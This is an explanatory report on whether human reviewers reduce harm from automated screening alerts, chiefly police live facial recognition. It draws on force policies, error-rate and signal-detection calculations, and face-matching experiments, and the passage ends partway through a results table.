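# Whether Human Review Reduces Harm from Automated Screening Alerts

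## How a screening alert reaches a human reviewer

A screening system compares people, documents or behaviour with stored records or a statistical model, and raises an alert when the match is close enough. Police forces use such systems to check faces in a crowd, child welfare agencies use them on reports of neglect, and benefits offices use them on claims. In many of these systems, a human reviewer has to accept or dismiss the alert before anyone acts on it. Governments often present this review as the protection against the system's mistakes, but evidence is needed to establish whether it protects people. That is hard to establish when the reviewer cannot search the stored records and does not know how often the alerts are correct.

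Human review can reduce harm from screening alerts but is not guaranteed to. Reviewers can keep an alert from hurting the wrong person if they check information the system lacked, such as an identity document or a case file. They can add much less if they only look at the same two photographs the system compared, already knowing its result. Reviewers also cannot correct cases the system missed, because those cases never raised an alert.

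### From the camera to the street

Live facial recognition, in which police cameras check passing faces against a watchlist, illustrates the whole process, partly because forces publish their procedures. In England, Dorset Police's policy *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) requires staff to finalise the watchlist no more than 24 hours before the cameras go up. The watchlist holds photographs, mostly taken in police custody, of people the force wants to find. It is one kind of reference database, a set of stored records that a screening system checks for matches. Software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.

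At the site, people walk through a zone where the camera gets a usable image. Current systems typically need 20 to 100 pixels between the eyes, and an ordinary two-megapixel camera can cover three or four people side by side. The software makes a template of each face it detects and compares the template with the watchlist. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the system raises an alert if the score is above a set threshold. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, thresholds run from 0 to 1. Dorset Police use 0.64, and the system immediately deletes the face data of passers-by who score below that.

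An alert shows an officer the face from the video, the photograph from the watchlist, and the score. An operator at the screen can dismiss the alert. Otherwise, an engagement officer on the street makes the final decision on whether to approach the person. Both have little time to decide because the person is walking away.

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers a pilot on the railways, does not allow officers to arrest, search or detain someone based on an alert alone. Officers should make further checks first. But if the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that waiting is not an option, the officer may use those powers and check afterwards.

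Some alerts pass through more people. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses live facial recognition at ports to find people with deportation orders or immigration-related charges. Under its *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), a police officer reviews the alert and passes it to an immigration officer only if the images seem to match. The immigration officer reviews it again, then sends a description of the person to a colleague, who makes the approach. The immigration officer sees only alerts that the police officer has accepted, and almost certainly knows this.

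### Passport gates, watchlists, ranked lists and risk scores

A passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport, and raises an alert when they do not match. The Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) distinguishes this kind of verification, which phones also perform, from the searches that police run.

A live watchlist search is one-to-many, meaning that the software compares each passing face with every photograph on the list, typically several hundred to a few thousand at British Transport Police. The reviewer's task therefore differs from a passport check, where the traveller supplies the photograph. In a watchlist alert, the software has picked the photograph for its resemblance to the passer-by, so when the alert is false, the reviewer has to tell apart two similar-looking strangers.

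Ranked candidate lists come from searches made after an event, such as when a detective wants to identify someone in a still from a shop camera. Under *Retrospective Facial Recognition*, the policy of London's Metropolitan Police on these searches, the software returns possible matches in order of similarity, each with a score, and a trained user decides whether any is viable. Users of the Police National Database, which British forces share, can search about 19 million custody images and run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to a government *Summary* (2025) of tests on its algorithm. The list has a top entry even when the person sought has never been in custody, unless every candidate falls below a minimum score.

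When an alert comes from a risk score, the reviewer reads a case instead of comparing faces. Ben Green (2022) discusses a well-known example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool from Pennsylvania, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The tool estimates the likelihood that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Child welfare workers see the estimate when they decide which families to investigate, so a high score works as an alert. It is hard to establish whether the alert was true, because the investigation may itself change what happens to the child.

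### What the reviewer can and cannot see

Reviewers have little evidence for judging an alert from a live watchlist search. Dorset officers have the two images and the score, and they allow for conditions that might have caused an error, such as poor light or a face turned down. According to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, its officers weighed much the same things during a five-month trial in 2026. British Transport Police's system also gives reviewers some context on why the person may be of interest, which Dorset Police do not mention.

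Neither British force describes showing the reviewer other photographs of the listed person, although a force may well hold several from different years. Neither describes showing the share of similar alerts that proved true, or any near-matches. The reviewer sees only the match that crossed the threshold, but if three other people on the list scored just under it, that would be a useful warning that the face is a common type.

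An officer on the street has the large advantage of being face to face with the person, and can look at the face from another angle, ask for a name and check a document. But the police have to stop an innocent passer-by to make these checks, so part of the harm has already happened before the officer gets the best evidence.

Users of a ranked list see rival candidates and which one the machine put first. The Metropolitan Police instruct them not to assume that a high rank means a match. A user who accepts a candidate must write a report that names the facial features in common and confirms that they considered image quality, lighting and the time between the two photographs. A user inclined to reject a candidate because of such factors should consider asking a colleague for a second look, but the policy has no equivalent instruction for acceptances. An accepted match does, however, go to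 an investigator as a lead that needs corroboration, not as proof of identity.

### Two errors and how to count them

An alert is true if it concerns a target, meaning someone or something the system's operators want to find, and false otherwise. A target is missed if it raises no alert or if the reviewer dismisses the alert. Lowering the threshold for an alert catches more targets but also produces more false alerts. At the settings that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use, independent testers found that the algorithm had an 89% chance of recognising a listed person and, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone else. Review can remove false alerts, but it cannot recover the roughly one listed person in nine whom the software fails to recognise, and it adds to the misses whenever a reviewer dismisses a true alert.

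The false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of non-targets screened, while precision is the share of alerts that are true. The Western Australian trial scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect, so precision was about 97%. The force reports the errors as 0.00065% of faces, which is effectively a false alert rate because nearly everyone who passes is a non-target. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of targets among all who are screened. If the same crowd had contained only one listed person, the same 9 errors would have meant that nine in ten alerts were false. Dorset Police accept a false alert rate of up to 1 in 1,000, though they expect to do much better. That limit would allow nearly 1,400 false alerts in a crowd as large as the Western Australian trial's.

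The basic measure of a reviewer's performance is the acceptance rate, the share of alerts the reviewer confirms. It means little unless it is calculated separately for true and false alerts. A reviewer who confirms 95% of both kinds does well on the true alerts but stops only one false alert in twenty. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, measures two aspects of this performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer separates true alerts from false ones, and the criterion is how readily the reviewer says yes. A reviewer who only becomes stricter will dismiss more true alerts as well as more false ones, with no gain in sensitivity.

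Automation bias and alert fatigue can make a reviewer perform worse than these abilities would suggest. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence, which can lead a reviewer to accept too many alerts. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention or response after many alerts that proved false or unimportant, and it can lead a reviewer to ignore too many.

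Police statistics use some of these words differently. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), which sets out the standard definitions for forces in England and Wales, counts an alert as a "false alert" once the operator judges that the two images show different people. It becomes a "confirmed false alert" only if officers speak to the person and establish the mistake, but they do not normally approach someone whose alert the operator has dismissed. If the operator was wrong, a wanted person walks away and the alert is recorded as false. It does not count as a "missed alert" either, since that term covers only listed people who set off no alert. Forces can measure the software's misses by putting police staff on a special watchlist and sending them past the camera.

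Dorset Police plan to record two false alert rates: a "system" rate, before the operator has looked at the alerts, and an "operational" rate, after the operator has dismissed those that seem wrong. The difference between them is the number of false alerts the operator removed, relative to the size of the crowd. It doesn't count true alerts that the operator dismissed by mistake.

### From an error to a harm

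The harm from a wrong classification depends on what people do next. A false alert that an operator dismisses in two seconds does the passer-by almost no harm. If the operator accepts it, it may lead to a question, a search or an arrest, or, in a benefits system, to a refused payment. A missed target may be a wanted man who goes on to attack someone, or a child who stays in danger. Counting only the gravest outcome leaves out the lesser harms. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* takes its headline from a claim by the Metropolitan Police, but it also includes Shaun Thompson, whom a London camera wrongly identified in February 2024 and who called being stopped "intimidating" and "aggressive". The absence of arrests may owe as much to identity checks on the street as to the review of the images.

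Whether review reduces harm also depends on the alternative. If a hypothetical system raises 100 false alerts in a year and reviewers dismiss 60 of them, review spares 60 people a stop compared with acting on every alert. But police still stop 40 people they would have left alone without the system. If a better procedure would have dismissed 90 of the alerts, 30 of those 40 stops were avoidable. People who disagree about human review are often comparing it with different alternatives.

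The comparison with no system is the most demanding, because it has to count benefits too. The Metropolitan Police credit live facial recognition with helping officers arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Officers would presumably have found some of them later without it. The scanning itself has to be weighed against these arrests. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, objected in the BBC article that cameras had scanned more than three million people in London in a year. Human review doesn't address that objection, because it begins after the scan.

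### Three views of the reviewer

Police forces and the Home Office see review as an effective safeguard. The Home Office states in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* that a trained officer always checks what the system has found, and that this makes a wrongful arrest "far less likely". When tests showed that the Police National Database's algorithm was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups in certain circumstances, the authorities procured a new algorithm and, in the meantime, reminded users of the existing "manual safeguards". In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, argued for wider use, partly on the grounds that a police officer makes the final decision. Review is plausibly a safeguard, at least compared with acting on every alert, but the guide gives accuracy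 figures only for the algorithm and not for the officers who check its results.

Green takes nearly the opposite view. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion and 7 ask for "meaningful" human involvement, a term that none of them defines precisely. He argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify, and people who override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases. In one study he cites, London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. He also argues that ineffective review does harm by giving officials a false sense of security about adopting a poor system and by shifting blame from those who chose the system to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested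 a man on a wrong facial recognition match, both the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the people who had handled the case. Green holds that this shift in blame would be a problem even if review worked.

Much of Green's evidence comes from judges and laypeople weighing a risk score, which is a different task from comparing two faces, so it cannot establish how well a watchlist reviewer performs. The evidence is also mixed, since Green notes an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

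Results like that support a third position, that the value of review depends on how an agency designs it, meaning what the reviewer can see, in what order, and with how much time. Green partly agrees. He calls the possible gains an open empirical question and cites experiments in which people did better when they had to commit to a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's. But he doubts that design can fully fix the problems with review, and he wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. He argues that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

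## What probability theory predicts about a second, human check

To work out whether a human check should reduce harm, we need only know how common targets are, how often the system detects them, how often it raises false alerts, and what shares of true and false alerts the reviewer accepts. The calculation can't replace measurement, but it shows which measurements matter. It also rules out some plausible assumptions, such as that a second check always makes a system safer.

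### From error rates to precision

Suppose a system screens $N$ people, and a share $b$ of them are targets. It detects a share $s$ of the targets and raises a false alert on a share $a$ of everyone else. The number of true alerts, $T$, and the number of false alerts, $F$, are then

$$T = N b s, \qquad F = N(1-b)a$$

and precision, $q$, is $T/(T+F)$. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, written as counts of people.

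In a hypothetical crowd of 1,000,000 people, 100 are targets. The system detects 90% of the targets and raises one false alert for every 10,000 non-targets. It therefore produces 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so its precision is 90/190, or 47%. Even with this low error rate, more than half of the people it flags are not targets. If the crowd contained only 10 targets, there would still be about 100 false alerts but only 9 true ones, and precision would fall to 8%.

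Precision, the share of alerts that are genuine, usually depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. If an alarm system caught all 20 and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of its alarms would be genuine. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that figure only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would lower it to about 2%. The false alarm rate has the larger effect because it applies to nearly a million records, while the detection rate applies to only 20.

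For a watchlist, the false alert rate also depends on the length of the list. The US standards agency gives the relation in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022). If the software compares a face separately with each of $n$ photographs, and each comparison has a chance $m$ of wrongly crossing the threshold, the false alert rate is

$$a = 1-(1-m)^n$$

which is close to $nm$ when $m$ is very small. To achieve one false alert per 10,000 passers-by with a list of 1,000 photographs, each comparison can go wrong only about once in 10 million times. Doubling the list doubles the false alerts. In the worked example, it would cut precision from 47% to 31% if none of the added people were in the crowd. Most algorithms work this way, but NIST notes that some keep the false alert rate steady as the list grows.

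### When review reduces total harm

A reviewer checks the 190 alerts. In an experiment reported in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), untrained volunteers accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of the most convincing false ones. A reviewer with those acceptance rates would confirm about 60 of the 90 true alerts and 21 of the 100 false ones, raising precision from 47% to 74%. Compared with acting on every alert, review would spare 79 people a false intervention but miss 30 more targets.

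Review prevents 79 interventions against the wrong person but loses 29.7 targets (before rounding), a ratio of about 2.7. It therefore reduces total harm only if missing a target does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as intervening against the wrong person. This limit changes greatly with the number of targets in the crowd, even if the machine and the reviewer perform as well as before.

| Targets in the crowd | Precision before review | Precision after review | False interventions avoided | Targets lost | Review helps if a missed target costs less than |
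|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 97% | 79 | 297 | 0.27 false interventions |
| 100 | 47% | 74% | 79 | 30 | 2.7 false interventions |
| 10 | 8% | 22% | 79 | 3 | 27 false interventions |

So this reviewer helps most when the alerts are least reliable. When nine in ten alerts are correct, most of the people the reviewer lets go are targets.

In general, review reduces harm if

$$c_F F(1-f) > c_M T(1-t) + R$$

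where $c_F$ is the harm from one false intervention and $c_M$ the harm from one missed target. $F$ and $T$ are the numbers of false and true alerts before review, and $f$ and $t$ are the shares of them that the reviewer accepts. $R$ is the total cost of review, including staff time and any harm from delay. The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm and expense that review adds. If checking each of the 190 alerts costs a twentieth as much as a false intervention, $R$ is 9.5 false interventions and the limit falls from 2.7 to 2.3.

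*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads fields on financial documents. Review is better than immediate acceptance only if the machine's chance of being right is below a limit. The limit is one minus the error rate after review, minus the cost of review as a fraction of the loss from an error. The rule uses a single figure for the loss, so it fits screening only if both errors are equally bad. If the cost of review is left out, review is better in the example with 100 targets, because 47% of alerts are true and the limit is 73% (the reviewer still gets 27% of alerts wrong). With 1,000 targets, 90% of alerts are true and the limit is 68%, so review does more harm than good.

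Both rules compare review with acting on every alert. Compared with having no system, the reviewed system in the example with 100 targets finds 60 of them and causes 21 false interventions, so it is a net benefit if a missed target is at least 0.35 times as harmful as a false intervention. Having no system is therefore best when this ratio is below 0.35, the reviewed system is best between 0.35 and 2.7, and acting on every alert is best above 2.7. The 0.35 threshold ignores the cost of the equipment and the intrusion of scanning a million faces.

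That last result poses a problem for police forces, which describe the people on their watchlists as dangerous but also insist on human review. The two positions are consistent if officers are much better than the volunteers at telling true alerts from false ones, if alerts are much less precise than in the example, or if a wrongful stop is nearly as harmful as a missed suspect. A force could also defend review on the grounds of rights rather than harm reduction, by holding that it may not stop someone on an automated alert alone.

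### How strict a reviewer should be

A reviewer's acceptance rates are partly a matter of choice. The volunteers who accepted 67% of true matches could have accepted 90% by giving doubtful pairs the benefit of the doubt, at the price of accepting more false ones. Signal detection theory, which separates this choice from ability, assumes that each alert gives the reviewer an impression of resemblance, which is stronger on average for true alerts than for false ones. In the simplest version, the impressions from each kind of alert follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width and overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the point on the scale above which the reviewer says yes, measured from midway between the centres. Both follow from the acceptance rates:

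$$d' = z(t) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(t)+z(f)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Acceptance rates of 67% and 21% give a d′ of about 1.25 and a criterion of about 0.18, which is a slight lean towards "no".

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this framework to human oversight generally. It treats oversight as detecting a system's errors and counts it as effective only if it reliably reduces the system's risks. By that standard, making reviewers stricter is not necessarily enough to make an agency's oversight effective.

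The best criterion follows from a short argument. Before looking at the images, the reviewer should put the odds that an alert is true at $q/(1-q)$. The images then provide some evidence, which is $L$ times as likely to appear if the alert is true as if it is false. This $L$ is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by it. Dismissing the alert risks a missed target and accepting it risks a false intervention, so acceptance is the less harmful choice when

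$$L > \frac{1-q}{q}\times\frac{c_F}{c_M}$$

In the worked example, the first fraction is 100/90, or 1.1. If the two errors are equally bad, the reviewer should accept any pair of images that favours a true alert by more than 1.1 to 1. If a missed target is five times as bad as a false intervention, the threshold drops to 0.22, and the reviewer should accept some pairs that look more like two different people than one.

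A reviewer with the same d′ of 1.25 who followed the rule at five to one would accept 97% of true alerts and 72% of false ones. That would spare 28 people a false intervention and lose 3 targets, which is a modest but clear gain. The volunteers' criterion would do net harm at the same stakes because it would lose 30 targets. Apart from the resources the review uses, a reviewer who follows the rule and knows $q$ and the harm from each kind of error can't do worse on average than accepting everything, since that is one of the options. The limit of 2.7 therefore applies to people who use the volunteers' criterion, and better instructions could raise it without making anyone better at comparing faces.

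### Why the reviewer needs to know precision

The formula uses the precision of alerts rather than the share of targets in the population because the reviewer judges only people the system has flagged. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, start from the best criterion for someone working alone, which depends on the base rate. When an alert sounds, they replace the base rate with the probability of a real signal given the alert. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, make the same substitution.

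In the worked example, the odds are 9,999 to 1 against a random member of the crowd being a target. An alert is 9,000 times as likely for a target as for a non-target (0.9 divided by 0.0001), so it brings the odds down to 1.1 to 1 against. A reviewer who has heard that only 1 person in 10,000 is a target and starts from that figure ignores the evidence from the alert. Comparing two photographs is unlikely to make up for the missing factor of 9,000.

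Reviewers who don't know the precision have to guess it, and the table below shows the effect of guessing wrong. It assumes a d′ of 1.25, equal harm from the two errors, and a reviewer who applies the rule perfectly but with the wrong precision.

| Precision the reviewer believes in | True alerts accepted, of 90 | False alerts accepted, of 100 | Total errors on the 190 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89 | 87 | 88 |
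| 47% (correct) | 63 | 24 | 51 |
| 5% | 4 | 0 | 86 |
| 0.01% (the population base rate) | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Acting on every alert would produce 100 errors. A reviewer who believes that 90% of alerts are true removes only 12 of those errors, while one who believes that only 5% are true rejects almost every alert. Both are as good at comparing faces as a reviewer who knows the true percentage.

An agency could tell reviewers the precision of its alerts, but it would need to update the figure regularly. If the same cameras moved from a site with 100 targets per million people to one with 10, the evidence needed to accept an alert would rise tenfold. Reviewers might not adjust enough even if they had the new figure. Meyer and Kuchar review studies of tasks from quality inspection to military target detection in which people moved their criterion in the right direction but too little. Psychologists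 call this "sluggish beta", after the Greek letter for the likelihood ratio at the criterion.

Misjudging how much harm each type of error does has the same kind of effect. Lynn and Barrett (2014) show in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* that the most accurate criterion does not always produce the best results. In one of their simulated tasks, targets and non-targets are equally common, but a false alarm loses 15 points and a miss loses only 1. The most accurate criterion gives 84% correct answers and a value of 7.1 points, while a stricter one gives 82% and 7.5 points. An agency that ranks its reviewers by percentage correct could therefore reward the ones who do more harm.

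### Why the two checks are not independent

Multiplying the error rates of the machine and the reviewer gives their combined error rate only if the reviewer was tested on false matches as hard to reject as the ones the machine will produce. A strict threshold makes the machine's false matches harder to reject. If the machine wrongly flags 1 person in 10,000, and reviewers in tests wrongly accept 1 false match in 12, multiplying gives one failure in 120,000 people. The two together will fail more often than that if the machine's false matches are harder than those in the tests.

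The threshold removes pairs of strangers who look only somewhat alike and leaves the closest look-alikes. Edakoth and colleagues found that volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that only a lenient threshold would let through, but 21% of those that would pass a threshold a hundred times as strict. Using 21% instead of 8.5% gives a combined failure rate of about one in 48,000 people.

A strict threshold still reduces false interventions, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of the remaining false alerts. If the threshold cuts false alerts a hundredfold while the reviewer's false acceptance rate rises from 8.5% to 21%, false interventions fall about fortyfold.

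Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, point out that an algorithm often fails to match two pictures of one person because of poor image quality, a mask or an injury, which a human can easily notice. A false match at a strict setting, however, is likely to involve two people who share conspicuous features, which will mislead a human too. This plausibly explains why people and software misjudge the same pairs. The failures that a person could most easily correct are missed matches, which raise no alert.

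Larger databases can make the problem worse. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police booking photographs for the closest look-alike of a person who was not in the set. On a scale where 1 means an identical template, the average similarity between the person and the look-alike rose with the size of the set, from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41. They then asked 104 participants to study a face and pick it out of a six-photograph lineup in which the look-alike had replaced the real person. Participants picked the look-alike 8% of the time when it came from the smallest set, 9% when it came from the middle set and 20% when it came from the largest.

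These participants were witnesses relying on memory, not reviewers comparing two images, and the researchers used only eight target faces. They used the largest set only in the second phase of the experiment, with two of the faces replaced. But searching more photographs should produce more similar faces, and there is no obvious reason why side-by-side comparison would be unaffected.

A larger database affects ranked lists and live watchlists differently. In a ranked list, the top candidate will generally be a closer look-alike, so the reviewer's task gets harder. In a live watchlist with a fixed threshold, a longer list mainly produces more false alerts of about the same difficulty. If the operator raises the threshold to keep the number of false alerts down, the remaining ones are harder to reject because the matched pairs look more alike. Holding that number constant on a list ten times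 as long requires a false match rate per comparison ten times lower.

Even with fully independent information, a second check may add little if one checker is much better than the other. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity (d′) that a person and a warning system could reach together when their information is uncorrelated. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the machine has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, and it can perform worse than the machine alone if the person trusts the machine too little. The model's assumptions favor the human, who may also act when no alert has sounded.

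Douer and Meyer note that the person's information and the machine's must be imperfectly correlated, or one of them would be redundant. An identity check on the street meets that condition well, because a name and date of birth are almost unrelated to how much two faces resemble each other. The reviewer must also be able to absorb the information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the ability to notice relevant cues as a precondition for successful monitoring, and warns that badly designed screens or too little time can keep reviewers from noticing them.

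### Using review to justify a lower threshold

An agency that lowers the alert threshold to catch more targets, relying on a person to check every alert, can do worse than it did at the old threshold without review. In the worked example, the reviewer accepts 21% of false alerts. If the lower threshold raises the number of false alerts from 100 to 476, the reviewer will accept 100 of them, which is as many false interventions as the agency would have made at the old threshold with no review. The agency would also find fewer targets. Because the reviewer accepts only 67% of true alerts, the agency can find at most 67 of the 100 targets, however low the threshold goes, whereas the old system without review found 90.

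The break-even point is $1/f$, so it depends on how the reviewer handles the additional alerts. These should be less convincing, since they fell below the old threshold. If the reviewer accepts only 8.5% of them, the gain disappears at about a tenfold increase in false alerts instead of 4.8-fold. But the additional true alerts will also be poorer matches, and the reviewer may dismiss more of those. An agency can also reach the break-even point without changing the threshold, because by NIST's approximation a watchlist that grows from 1,000 to 4,800 people will produce 4.8 times as many false alerts.

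A lower threshold can still be right in principle. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor that alerts a human, where the two receive partly correlated information. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to best balance detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the monitor and human together, and that accounting for the human's workload can greatly improve their combined performance.

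Their argument supports choosing the threshold and the review procedure together, but not lowering the threshold merely because a reviewer exists. Suppose a lower threshold raises detected targets from 90 to 95 and false alerts from 100 to 200. After review, the agency finds about 3 more targets and makes 21 more false interventions, which is worthwhile only if a missed target is more than 6 times as harmful as a false intervention. But an agency that weighs the harms that way would do better to keep the old threshold and act on every alert, because this reviewer does more harm than good whenever a missed target is more than 2.7 times as harmful. The lower threshold makes sense only with a better reviewer, or with one who uses a more suitable criterion.

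### What review does to differences between groups

Review can reduce the number of false interventions in every group and still leave one group relatively worse off. For two groups, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their false alert rates and $f_1$ and $f_2$ the shares of those false alerts that the reviewer accepts. After review, the ratio between the groups' rates of false intervention is

$$\frac{a_1 f_1}{a_2 f_2} = \frac{a_1}{a_2}\times\frac{f_1}{f_2}$$

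Suppose the system raises 100 false alerts per million people in one group and 10 per million in another. If reviewers accept 20% of the false alerts in both groups, 20 and 2 remain, and the ratio is still ten to one. If they accept 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, 30 and 2 remain, and the ratio rises to fifteen to one, although the absolute gap shrinks from 90 people per million to 28. In that second case, a police force that said review had spared 70 people per million in the first group and a critic who said it had made the disparity worse would both be telling the truth.

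The initial ratio can arise even if the algorithm works equally well on every group. NIST shows that a group's false alert rate also depends on who is in the database. For example, a watchlist might contain 900 men and 100 women. If the software is equally accurate for both sexes and never confuses a man with a woman, a man walking past is nine times as likely as a woman to set off a false alert, because the watchlist contains nine times as many people he could be mistaken for. Real algorithms make some false matches across groups, which would narrow this ratio.

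Human review can widen or narrow the difference between groups, depending on whether reviewers struggle with the same faces as the software. If the software produces false alerts ten times as often for one group as for another, reviewers would have to accept that group's false alerts at one tenth the rate they accept the other's to remove the disparity. They would have to do so without knowing which alerts are false and without seeing the ratio, since they judge one alert at a time.

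## Experiments on reviewers who see only the matched pair

The calculations in the last section require the shares of true and false alerts that a reviewer accepts. The best estimates come from laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, people compare one photograph with another, or with a short list of candidates, and decide whether any of them shows the same person. They see nothing else from the database, and the experimenters usually don't tell them how many of the matches are true.

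### Two photographs and no verdict

Edakoth and colleagues came close to reproducing the alerts a modern system would send reviewers. They ran four commercial algorithms on 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 pairs of strangers. These four thresholds defined three bands of strictness. From each band, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers, excluding twins, and added three true pairs, each showing one person on two different days.

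The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. In the main results, "not sure" counts as "different". The volunteers had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. They did not know the algorithm's decisions or its accuracy.

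| Band | Chance of a false match per comparison | False matches accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Strictest | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Even without training, the volunteers caught most of the false matches in every band. Their detection rate fell from 91.5% in the loosest band to 79% in the strictest, and nearly all of that decline came between the middle band and the strictest. The share of false matches they accepted was therefore about two and a half times as high in the strictest band as in the loosest. The paper correctly says elsewhere that this share more than doubled, but its discussion says that detection "dropped by more than half", which does not fit these figures.

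The criterion also fell, which Edakoth and colleagues describe as a less conservative standard for the hardest pairs. But the volunteers probably kept one standard throughout and found the strictest band's strangers harder to tell apart. They saw the pairs in random order and had no way of knowing which band a pair came from. The formula measures the criterion from midway between the two bell curves. If the false matches look more alike, that midpoint moves up by half the fall in d′, and the criterion drops by the same amount even if the volunteers judge exactly as before. Half the fall in d′ is 0.285, and the criterion fell by 0.28. Telling the volunteers to be stricter would have made them reject more true matches.

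The volunteers accepted only 67% of the true pairs, while the algorithms scored every true pair in the test above every false one. However, these true pairs were hard cases, because the researchers chose the lowest-scoring ones that still passed the strictest threshold. The algorithms' selections also overlapped so much that the 67% is based on just six pairs of photographs. Nine of each volunteer's 12 pairs were false, which may also have encouraged people to answer "different".

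With equally good photographs, reviewers would probably accept more than 67% of ordinary true alerts, and the case for review would be stronger than in the last section's example. If they accepted 90% of true alerts and still accepted 21% of false ones, review in the example with 100 targets would reduce harm as long as a missed target was less than about nine times as bad as a false intervention. With the 67% figure, the limit was 2.7 times.

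The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but volunteers found some algorithms' mistakes easier to catch. In the strictest band, the published d′ and criterion values imply that people accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should consider this difference when they choose software. Although 801 volunteers took part, each of those percentages comes from only three pairs of faces, so the evidence for a difference between particular products is limited. One very deceptive pair could account for much of the gap, however many volunteers judged it.

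The strictest band was also harder than a standard psychological test. Edakoth and colleagues compare their results with the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, for which software suggested pairs and people then helped choose among them. Participants achieved a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75 on versions of that test, against 1.24 on the strictest band. A reviewer's score on such a test may therefore overstate how well they would handle the errors of a strictly configured system.

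Police settings can be stricter than those tested. The Metropolitan Police's worst-case rate of one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, with a watchlist of 10,000, implies about one false match per 60 million comparisons. That is 60 times stricter than the strictest end of the strictest band. The researchers could not test such settings because their database had too few similar enough look-alikes, and they expect people to do worse there. Their photographs were also sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, while street cameras often capture faces at an angle or in shadow. The one-to-one format is less of a problem for live alerts, which also present a single pair, than for searches that return a list.

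### When the reviewer has a list to choose from

Reviewers might do better with a list because they can compare the candidates. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists built from real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest faces, as it did when the passport office checked whether someone already held a passport under another name. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not on the list, and they did not know how often the applicant was included.

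In the first experiment, 36 students answered correctly on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The photographs of the same adult were almost ten years apart on average. A second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and included passport staff:

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
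| Passport officers who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

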